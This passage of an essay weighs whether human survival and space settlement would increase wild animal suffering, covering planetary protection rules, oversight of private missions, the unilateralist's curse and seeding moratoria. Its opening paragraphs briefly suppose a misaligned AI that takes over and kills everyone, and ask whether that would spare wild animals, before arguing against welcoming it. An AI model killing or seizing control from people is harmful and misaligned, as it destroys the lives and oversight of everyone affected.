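Someone who has weighed all this and still thinks human survival would be bad for wild animals need not welcome an AI that killed everyone. Most people believe that humans have a right not to be killed, and that this right doesn't depend on what their descendants might do. It would be wrong to kill a couple because their grandchildren might run a cruel farm, even if that were quite likely. Most of the people an AI killed would have had nothing to do with any plan to terraform planets.

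A strict welfarist doesn't believe in such rights but has reason to doubt the calculation. Tadpoles might have better lives than they seem to, and the biocentrists might be right. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo discusses theorists who think humanity's existence has value beyond the welfare of future people. None of this guarantees that survival is good, but a mistaken decision to let humanity die out could not be corrected.

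Brauner and Grosse-Holz tested their conclusion on the most sceptical reader they could imagine, someone who cares mainly about reducing what is bad, is unlikely to change their mind and has unusual values. They think that targeted work against extinction in general is roughly neutral for this person, but that preventing extinction from misaligned AI is probably still good, because the AI would also settle space and would care less about the minds it created. Lukas Gloor, whom they quote, also makes an exception for AI alignment when he calls extinction work unpromising for people focused on avoiding the worst outcomes. This reasoning depends mainly on digital minds. If only wild animal suffering is counted, an AI with no interest in animals might well do less harm than people who love forests.

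Trying to cause extinction, or even campaigning against efforts to prevent it, would also turn nearly everyone against people who worry about wild animals. Tomasik compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides do better over time by cooperating but each is tempted to take advantage of the other. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, the most successful strategies never stopped cooperating first, but they did retaliate. Tomasik therefore suggests a bargain in which people who fear suffering accept space settlement and its supporters agree to stronger safeguards.

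If one donor gave $1 million to promote settling space and another gave $1 million to oppose it, their donations might largely cancel out. They could instead put the $2 million into something both support, such as research on keeping animals healthy in space habitats. Tomasik thinks such a bargain is much more likely to prevent a substantial amount of suffering than a fight is to stop settlement altogether. The bargain would also leave people who worry about suffering better off if settling space would reduce suffering anyway, which he gives a 30% chance.

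A disaster might also fall short of extinction. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, argues that work to prevent extinction can be good even if the future would be worse than extinction, because it also prevents smaller catastrophes that could make the future worse still. For example, survivors of a nuclear war might be more violent and less concerned about animals, and their descendants might still settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept this argument for risks such as pandemics but think it applies less to misaligned AI, which is more likely to kill everyone if it kills billions.

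Extinction would also remove the only species that has ever tried to make life better for wild animals. Pearce, who cares deeply about suffering in nature, doubts that people who share his concern should welcome human extinction. He points out that only humans, or whatever replaces us, have the technical ability to end cruelty in the rest of the living world. An AI that took over might be able to help wild animals but have no wish to. If people survive with aligned AI, they might spread wild animals through the galaxy, but they could also learn how those animals feel and decide against it.

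## How could the risk be lowered if humanity survives?

People who decided against spreading wild animals could build on an existing law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which every major spacefaring country has joined, requires governments to explore other worlds "so as to avoid their harmful contamination". Space agencies call this planetary protection, which means keeping Earth's microbes off other worlds and any alien microbes off Earth.

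The treaty doesn't define harmful contamination, so agencies look to the voluntary guidelines of the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body. COSPAR (2026) bases its requirements on where a spacecraft is going and what it will do there.

| Mission | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Orbiter or lander at Venus | Documentation |
| Ordinary Mars lander | No more than 500,000 bacterial spores on the craft |
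| Mars lander that looks for living things, or visits places where microbes might grow | No more than 30 spores on the craft's surfaces, or on the parts that do the sensitive work |
| Crewed Mars mission | No fixed number, but the crew must monitor its microbes and have a quarantine plan |

Spores are dormant bacteria that survive heat and drying, so counting them is a good test of how clean a spacecraft is. Meeting the limits is affordable. The European Space Agency estimates that protection against contamination takes up to about 5% of the cost of landing its Rosalind Franklin rover on Mars, according to Avi Blizovsky (2026) on the Israeli science site Hayadan.

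The limits can't work the same way for astronauts, who each carry tens of trillions of bacteria. COSPAR says human missions should not relax the goals of planetary protection, but accepts that a crew working on the surface can't keep everything sealed in.

### What do the rules protect?

COSPAR's planetary protection policy aims to avoid spoiling research into how life began and to protect Earth from anything a returning spacecraft might bring back. It would also benefit any Martian microbes, because a clean lander brings them no competitors. The policy does not consider animals that might evolve a billion years later. It considers contamination of Mars only during the 50 years after a launch, and contamination of icy moons such as Europa during a period of 1,000 years.

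The rules may therefore weaken when they would matter most for wild animals. If scientists searched Mars thoroughly and found no life, contamination would threaten much less research, and terraforming would look more acceptable. The rules also mainly address accidents. NASA's policy seeks to avoid "inadvertent" contamination, according to *A Framework for Evaluating Forward Contamination Risk for Bio-ISRU Microorganisms* (Cowing, 2026). Someone who deliberately released microbes on a seemingly lifeless planet could argue that this harmed nothing.

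The rules have a bigger gap for other solar systems. The treaty covers "celestial bodies" without saying how far away they can be, so it arguably applies to a planet 100 light years away. But COSPAR's list of targets ends at the edge of our solar system, so missions to other stars have no category. A spore count would also miss the craft that Gros proposes, which could leave Earth with no microbes on board and build them on arrival.

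Šimčikas suggests lobbying to extend the rules to other solar systems. Advocates wouldn't have to mention animals, because seeding distant planets could also confuse a later search for alien life, which is the kind of harm COSPAR already tries to prevent. COSPAR can also act fairly quickly. It discussed its new policy on icy worlds at a meeting in April 2024 and approved it in November 2025. But a rule justified by the search for life would allow seeding once a probe had checked that a planet was lifeless, and Gros wants to seed lifeless planets.

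### How are the rules changing?

In September 2026, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, ordered the agency to move away from detailed limits on microbes and instead require each mission to keep the chance of harmful contamination to 1 in 10,000 or less, a limit that dates from the 1960s. Missions that search for life keep their existing requirements. Isaacman asked for recommendations on the wider rules by December. *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman* (Cowing, 2026) reproduces the order.

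COSPAR's planetary protection panel endorsed a similar option for Mars on September 29, according to *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update* (Cowing, 2026). The proposal would let mission teams choose between the old limits and a calculation of the risk over 50 years. It then went to COSPAR's governing bureau for approval.

A calculation of contamination risk could be stricter or looser than a spore count, depending on its assumptions. A team that showed convincingly that nothing from Earth could grow at its landing site might be able to skip some of the cleaning. A limit on the risk from each mission also doesn't limit the total risk. If 1,000 missions each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating Mars, the chance that at least one would do so is about 10%.

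The rules are currently least definite for crewed missions, even though settlers are the most likely to bring animals. *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update and Status*, a January 2026 presentation by Benardini, Lalime and colleagues, lists NASA's interim directive on human missions to Mars as cancelled and describes work on a new approach.

### Who checks private missions?

The Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space and requires "authorization and continuing supervision". But supervision can miss undeclared cargo. In 2019 a privately funded Israeli lander crashed on the Moon carrying thousands of dormant tardigrades, animals less than a millimetre long. An American foundation had added them to the cargo without telling the lander's operators. Tardigrades can't breed on the Moon, but a container of spores bound for another star could get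 past inspectors in the same way.

American rules matter most because the United States was responsible for 217 of the world's 329 commercial launches in 2025 (Inman, Baumgaertner and colleagues, *U.S. Space Dominance*, 2026). Separate agencies license launches, radio signals and cameras that photograph Earth. None clearly has authority over everything else a private spacecraft might do, such as what a lander does on another planet.

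The Commerce Department is trying to fill this gap with a new certificate for unusual missions. Companies would file one application for several agencies to review together. The law firm Pillsbury describes the scheme as voluntary, with a presumption of approval, fixed deadlines and limited grounds for refusal. The 2025 presidential order behind it explicitly excluded human spaceflight, according to an earlier Pillsbury summary, so the certificate might cover a robotic seeding mission but apparently not a ship carrying settlers.

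The Office of Space Commerce chose four companies for a trial in November 2026 and is now asking the public to comment on the application form, according to its *Space Commerce Certification* page. Commenters could propose adding a question about whether the craft carries living things, or equipment for making them, and whether it will leave them anywhere. Answering would cost companies almost nothing, and the government would at least learn of a seeding mission before launch. The question wouldn't stop a company that lied or one that launched from another country.

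### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose 20 groups could each seed a planet, and seeding is in fact a bad idea. Each group studies the question carefully and independently, but has a 5% chance of wrongly judging seeding worthwhile. The chance that at least one group seeds a planet is then 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. When any group can act alone, the most optimistic one determines the outcome, a problem that Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas named the unilateralist's curse.

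If the 20 groups voted and followed the majority, the chance of a mistake would fall from 64% to about one in two billion, assuming they make their mistakes independently. If they had all read the same paper that overconfidently claimed tadpoles are happy, they might all make the same mistake, and voting wouldn't prevent it.

AI could make the unilateralist's curse worse by making probes easier to design. If 100 groups could build one, and each still had an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to launch, the chance of at least one launch would be over 99%.

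One remedy is for a group that finds itself alone in favour of seeding to treat the others' reluctance as evidence that it may have missed something. This is good advice when the groups disagree about facts, such as how often animals would evolve, but less convincing when they disagree about values. Mautner may know everything that a welfarist knows about tadpoles and still want to launch a seeding mission, because he thinks the existence of life matters more than what living things feel.

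### Could a moratorium work?

The moratorium that Soryl and Sandberg propose would take the decision away from the most optimistic group. But the groups most willing to sign may be those that were unlikely to launch anyway. If 18 of the 20 groups each have a 1% chance of launching and two enthusiastic groups each have a 40% chance, the average is still about 5%.

| Who signs and keeps the moratorium | Chance that somebody launches |
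|---|---|
| Nobody | 70% |
| The 18 cautious groups | 64% |
| The two enthusiastic groups | 17% |
| All 20 | 0% |

A moratorium with 18 signatures might look like a success, but it would change very little unless it bound the seeding enthusiasts, probably through somebody they depend on. A group with a kilogram of spores still needs a rocket, and only a few countries and companies can send anything out of the solar system. If the governments that license those rockets refused to approve cargo meant for seeding, they would restrict the enthusiasts whether or not they had signed. The public register proposed in *A Call to Address Humanity's Cosmic Footprint* would make violations easier to spot. Enforcement gets harder as rockets become cheaper and more countries build them.

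People would also need to agree on how the moratorium could end. If all 20 groups had to consent, any one of them could block a good project. With a 5% chance of each group wrongly objecting, the chance of at least one wrongful objection would again be 64%. Requiring a large majority would be better. Blocking a good project by mistake is less serious than seeding a planet by mistake, since people can vote again but may not be able to remove the life.

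Sivula discusses a more flexible standard from the philosopher Tony Milligan, who would allow seeding if we knew the bacteria posed no significant threat. Milligan would accept less certainty if the danger of human extinction rose. That makes sense for someone who mainly wants life to continue, but it would weaken a moratorium. Many people already believe that AI may soon kill everyone, and any of them who wanted to seed planets could say the danger was already high enough.

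### Settling space with fewer animals

A moratorium on directed panspermia would not cover settlers who bring animals. In its 2025 analysis of advanced AI, Wild Animal Initiative suggests finding out which kinds of settlement are least likely to involve animals. Its science director would worry much more about settling Mars than Venus. People on Mars would live on the ground. The surface of Venus is hot enough to melt lead, and temperatures are comfortable only high in the atmosphere, so people there would live in floating stations and be less likely to keep animals.

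The two planets might not differ much at first, because the earliest settlers on either would live indoors and could choose whether to keep hens. Later, people could warm the ground outside a Martian base, whereas an animal outside a station on Venus would have nowhere to live. COSPAR's rules are also much less strict for Venus. But space agencies and companies have many reasons to prefer Mars, and concern for animals that don't exist yet is unlikely to change their minds.

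It may be more realistic to ask people who want a green Mars to stop at plants and microbes. They would still get forests, and DeBenedictis and colleagues already treat animals as optional. But one person could undo the policy. In 1859 a landowner in Australia released about two dozen rabbits for hunting, and within a century the country had hundreds of millions. Once frogs could survive outdoors on Mars, someone might be able to start a wild population with a single jar of fertilized eggs.

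Designers of space habitats have an easier task because they don't need anyone else to agree. Most of the animals in a habitat would probably be mites and springtails that arrived in soil from Earth. Builders could instead make soil from crushed moon rock, plant compost and microbes grown in tanks. Dead leaves would probably rot more slowly without the animals that shred them, so gardeners might have to do some of the shredding. Builders would need to decide this before bringing in any soil from Earth, since removing mites later could mean emptying the habitat. If mites did get in, for example on a smuggled potted plant, they would at least be confined to one habitat.

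### Could advocacy backfire?

Settlers will make these choices only if somebody gives them a reason to. Šimčikas thinks people may be easier to persuade about space than about Earth. Many people believe that nature on Earth is best left alone and that wild animals' suffering here isn't our fault. But leaving Mars alone means leaving it without animals, and if settlers released frogs there, the frogs' suffering would be partly the settlers' fault.

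He also notes that the wish to leave nature untouched is one of the main reasons people are reluctant to spread life to other planets. Advocates who argue against that wish in order to help animals on Earth could therefore weaken a strong reason for leaving Mars alone.

Šimčikas worries more about publicity, because the more people hear about seeding planets, the more likely somebody is to try it. He was unsure whether to publish his own article. He suggests academic papers and talks to small audiences until advocates know more about how people react. In the example with 20 groups, if publicity inspired another 20, the chance that somebody launches would rise from 64% to 87%. To bring it back to 64%, the same publicity would have to cut each group's chance of deciding to launch from 5% to 2.5%.

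This is a good reason not to publish instructions for a cheap probe, but a weaker reason to keep quiet about terraforming, which is already the subject of films, workshops and videos with millions of views. Šimčikas acknowledges that the ideas may be so obvious that secrecy achieves nothing. People who hear about seeding only from its supporters may also be the most likely to try it.

No organization is in a good position to make the case. Wild Animal Initiative acknowledges in its analysis that talking about animals in space sounds very strange, and groups that work on wild animal welfare are trying to show that caring about it is normal. The analysis's author, speaking personally, has suggested an argument that doesn't require believing that wild animals have bad lives. Someone can think that most pet dogs live well and still hesitate to recommend a dog to people who have no idea how to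 look after one.

### Would it help to persuade AI developers?

If AI systems end up planning space settlements, a few AI developers could affect more animal habitats than leafleting could. The philosopher Peter Singer and several colleagues have proposed that AI systems reduce harm to animals when doing so places little burden on people. Choosing mite-free soil for a new habitat might meet that standard, but refusing to build a lake that settlers badly wanted would not.

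Current models give animals more weight when a user asks them to, so developers can probably make some difference. But Wild Animal Initiative warns that an AI told to care about wild animals might protect their freedom from interference at the expense of their welfare. It therefore wants some effort spent on working out which values to ask developers for and gathering the data that even a well-meaning AI would need.

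A research agenda on AI and animals that began as a 2025 fellowship project raises further doubts. Lobbying for animals might prompt industries that profit from them to lobby as well. Since today's models already express fairly humane values, it may be easier to make them worse than better. And the values a company gives today's models might not carry over to much more powerful ones.

According to the agenda, at most about a dozen people devote any part of a full-time job to reducing the harm that advanced AI could do to animals. Most of them organize conferences, train newcomers or build networks, and few have tried anything that would affect animals directly. The agenda applies two tests to any proposal: whether the intended change would be good, and whether trying to make it would succeed without doing greater harm in some other way.

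One of the agenda's examples is a law against AI-designed ecosystems full of species that have huge numbers of young. Someone who thinks most tadpoles have bad lives would say the law passes the first test. According to the agenda, it would probably fail the second. Animal advocates have far too little influence to get such a law passed, and gaining enough could change their movement in ways that mattered more than the law. Regulators would also have to write the law before anyone had built such an ecosystem, so they might ban the wrong thing.

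The agenda concludes that, with present knowledge, the area is not a priority. Digital minds will probably matter more, and the agenda expresses doubt that any known measure would reliably improve the future once everyone it affects is counted.

### Is the far future too uncertain to steer?

Vaintrob and West object that the effects of today's actions may not survive an upheaval caused by AI, and their objection applies to every measure here. A company's promise to consider animals might end when the company does. Public sympathy for frogs might last longer, but nobody knows what it would lead people to do in a world run largely by machines.

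The objection is weaker against a measure that stops a particular launch, because the planet would stay lifeless unless another group seeded it later. If that group launched 200 years afterwards, the delay would prevent only 200 years of wildlife out of perhaps 500 million. The delay would matter much more if people learned enough in that time for the second group to change its plans.

Advocates can also limit the consequences of their mistakes. The research agenda recommends that anyone who starts a project write down what it assumes about the future, and commit to reconsidering the project if those assumptions prove wrong. For example, a group that campaigns for humane parks in space habitats assumes that habitats will have parks. If the first few large habitats have none, the group should switch to other work.
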